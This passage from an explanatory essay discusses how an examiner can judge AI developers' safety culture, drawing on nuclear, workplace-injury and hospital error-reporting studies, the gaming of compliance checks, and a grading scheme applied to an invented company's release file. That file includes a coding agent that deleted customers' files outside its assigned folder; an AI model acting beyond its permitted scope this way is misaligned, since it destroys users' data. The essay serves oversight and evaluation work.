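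The choice of outcomes and survey questions also matters. The overall score had no significant relation to workers' accident rate in either year, so a researcher who looked only at accidents might have concluded that safety culture was irrelevant. Nearly everyone agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, with an average of 6.54 out of 7, and this part of the survey was unrelated to most of the outcomes. An AI company's staff would probably agree as strongly, so it is better to ask them what their managers do.

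Nobody has established what score counts as healthy. The nuclear sites averaged 5.61, but if an AI developer announced the same score, readers would learn almost nothing from it unless other developers had answered the same questions.

There are also too few leading AI developers to repeat this study on them. Morrow and colleagues describe earlier research on 13 offshore oil and gas installations, where the correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and no correlation with the nuclear sites' overall score was that strong. Comparing many releases or teams within each company would be more practical.

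### Which came first

These correlations don't show that a good culture prevents trouble, because trouble can also lower people's opinion of their managers. The 2010 performance records even include several months before the survey.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) examined this problem with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. Safety climate means employees' perceptions of their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. When researchers measured a group's climate first and counted injuries afterwards, the average correlation was −0.24, across 11 results. When they counted injuries first, it was −0.29, across ten. The margins of error overlap, so the safest reading is that climate and injuries could each influence the other. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had instead found a stronger link when climate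 was measured first.

The best sign that culture affects injuries comes from employees' ratings of managers' commitment to safety. These ratings had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, compared with −0.22 with earlier injuries. They were also the most dependable predictor of injuries that Beus and colleagues found.

Badly designed questionnaires can make the link between poor management and injuries look stronger than it is. Half of the flawed ones asked how dangerous the job was. People in dangerous jobs get hurt more often even under careful managers, so the answers partly measure the danger of the work rather than how well it is managed.

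A complaint made before a disaster is better evidence than one made afterwards. Staff interviewed after a public disaster will say that the culture was bad, and some of them will have come to think so because of the disaster. Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees wrote emails criticising the monitoring of tests. Those emails are better evidence than anything their colleagues said after the attack.

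### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

Another weakness of incident counts is that they miss incidents nobody reports. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported.

Amy Edmondson discovered how misleading such counts can be when she studied drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. She expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. Investigators looked for errors for six months by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. Units whose members rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study, which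 Edmondson published in 1996.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes, and her data contain a good test of it. The correlation between coaching and errors was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from staff reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by openness, and the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

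Edmondson's study was small, and she could not separate the errors people made from the errors people found, so it is not evidence that open teams make fewer mistakes. Good teams also do not always report more errors. In the systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, four of the six studies that looked at medication errors linked positive attitudes to fewer errors. Some of those studies relied on nurses' reports of their own errors, so they may also have failed to separate errors made from errors found.

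The finding matters when an examiner compares an open AI company with a secretive one. Suppose the open company has 50 incidents in a year and its staff report 40 of them, while the secretive one has 100 and its staff report five. A newspaper that counts reports will call the open company eight times as bad, although it had half as many incidents.

But an open company can also have many incidents. Any company could claim that it only looks bad because it is honest, so an examiner needs a count that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. The examiner can run the same automated search on a random sample of each company's transcripts, much as Edmondson's investigators read the charts. The examiner can also compare the number of minor reports with the number of serious ones. A company whose staff report six serious incidents and no near misses almost certainly has near misses that nobody reported.

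It also matters where people take their concerns. In the nuclear study, workers complained more to the government regulator at sites where colleagues were less ready to question things (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 in the two years studied). Many complaints to outsiders suggest that people have given up on the internal channel, whereas frequent internal reporting can be a sign of trust. The worst combination is many complaints to the regulator and no internal reports.

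Companies can also suppress incident reports unintentionally. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. A bonus for a quarter without incidents would make an AI developer's figures look better but make them less reliable.

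### Learning to pass the checks

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published by Kroll and colleagues in July 2026, warns companies against treating safety culture as something they can install like an operating system, a comparison it borrows from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but it doesn't ensure that anyone takes them. A junior engineer may feel free to object to a launch, but the objection achieves nothing unless the company has already decided to accept the consequences of stopping.

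A company can appoint an official critic to argue against each launch, but experiments on teams have found that devil's advocates have little effect when their colleagues think they are only playing a part. A critic also needs independence, information and protection from retaliation.

Engineers who keep large internet services running offer a more promising example. They agree with managers in advance how much downtime a service may have, and once it exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but must then produce a post-mortem. An AI developer could make a similar rule for unresolved safety findings, but it would be harder to keep because downtime directly costs a company money, while many of the harms from a bad release fall on other people.

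The same objection applies to the five checks. A company that knows them can name an owner for every release, plan only tests it is sure to finish, and fill its warning log with trivial complaints that somebody answers within a day. Kroll and colleagues write that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and that companies sometimes produce compliance paperwork without reducing the risk.

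Gaming mostly weakens the evidence that the absence of a sign provides. In the calculation above, a release without the sign has a 3.6% chance of being irresponsible. Suppose companies learn to hide the sign, so that it appears in only 30% of irresponsible releases and 20% of responsible ones. The chance for a release without the sign is then 8.9%, only slightly below the 10% the examiner started with.

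An examiner can make the examination harder to game by relying on records that staff made for other purposes, such as server logs, calendar invitations and invoices from outside testers. The examiner can also choose which release to examine without notice and change some of the questions each year. Costly actions, such as OpenAI's cancelled Astra launch, are hard to fake.

### Grading a finding

Without the missing figure, an examiner has to judge how strong each finding is, and should write the judgement down so that others can dispute it. The judgement depends mostly on how well established the fact is and, if it is true, how many of 20 well-run releases would probably show the same thing.

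| Grade | How well established | How many of 20 well-run releases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One person's account, or an inference | Eight or more |
| Moderate | Two accounts from people who didn't get it from each other, or one record made at the time | Two to seven |
| Strong | A record made at the time, with the company's explanation checked against other records | One or none |

The finding gets the lower of the two grades. An anonymous claim that an executive falsified a test would be devastating if true, but it remains weak until something supports it. Four other rules prevent the commonest mistakes:

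- Findings with a shared cause count as one.
- A finding does not move up a grade because harm followed.
- A refusal to hand over a record counts against a company only if it probably has the record and has no good reason to withhold it.
- Evidence in the company's favour has to meet the same standard.

Here is the file of an invented company that released a coding agent on 14 May:

| Finding | Established? | Of 20 well-run releases | Grade |
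|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers left in April without giving a reason | Strong: staff lists | 12 | Weak |
| Managers chose the launch date to fit a conference | Strong: emails and the booking | 15 | Weak |
| Managers then cut testing from 15 days to six. They say automation made up the difference, but the test software had not changed | Strong: both test plans and the software's history | 4 | Moderate |
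| Staff logged 31 incidents in six months, against four at a rival | Strong: both logs | 10 | Weak |
| A former employee says an executive removed a bad result from the system card | Weak: one account | 0 | Weak |
| On 9 May a tester reported that the agent deleted customers' files outside its assigned folder. A manager replied "after launch", and engineers fixed it on 29 May | Strong: the email, the reply and the change log | 1 | Strong |

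The numbers in the third column are guesses. Another examiner might guess seven instead of four for the shortened testing, which wouldn't change its grade. If they guessed eight, the grade would change, and the two examiners should then discuss what they think well-run companies do.

The conference date and the shortened testing share a cause, so they count as one moderate finding. The departures and the incident count add little. The examiner should pursue the claim about the system card by asking for every draft of the card, but should not yet repeat the claim in public. The minutes confirm that the company delayed a different model in January after it failed a test. The company deserves some credit for that, although the delay doesn't show what happened in May.

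The deleted files are the decisive evidence. The company knew about a serious and foreseeable risk five days before launch and released the agent without a fix. That meets the definition of an irresponsible deployment even if no customer lost a file. Without this evidence, the other evidence would justify asking for more records but not making an accusation.

The company should see the finding before anyone publishes it, because it might reply that engineers had switched off the agent's ability to delete files until the repair was ready. If the change log shows that they did this before 14 May, the manager's "after launch" was a sensible answer, and the finding drops to weak.
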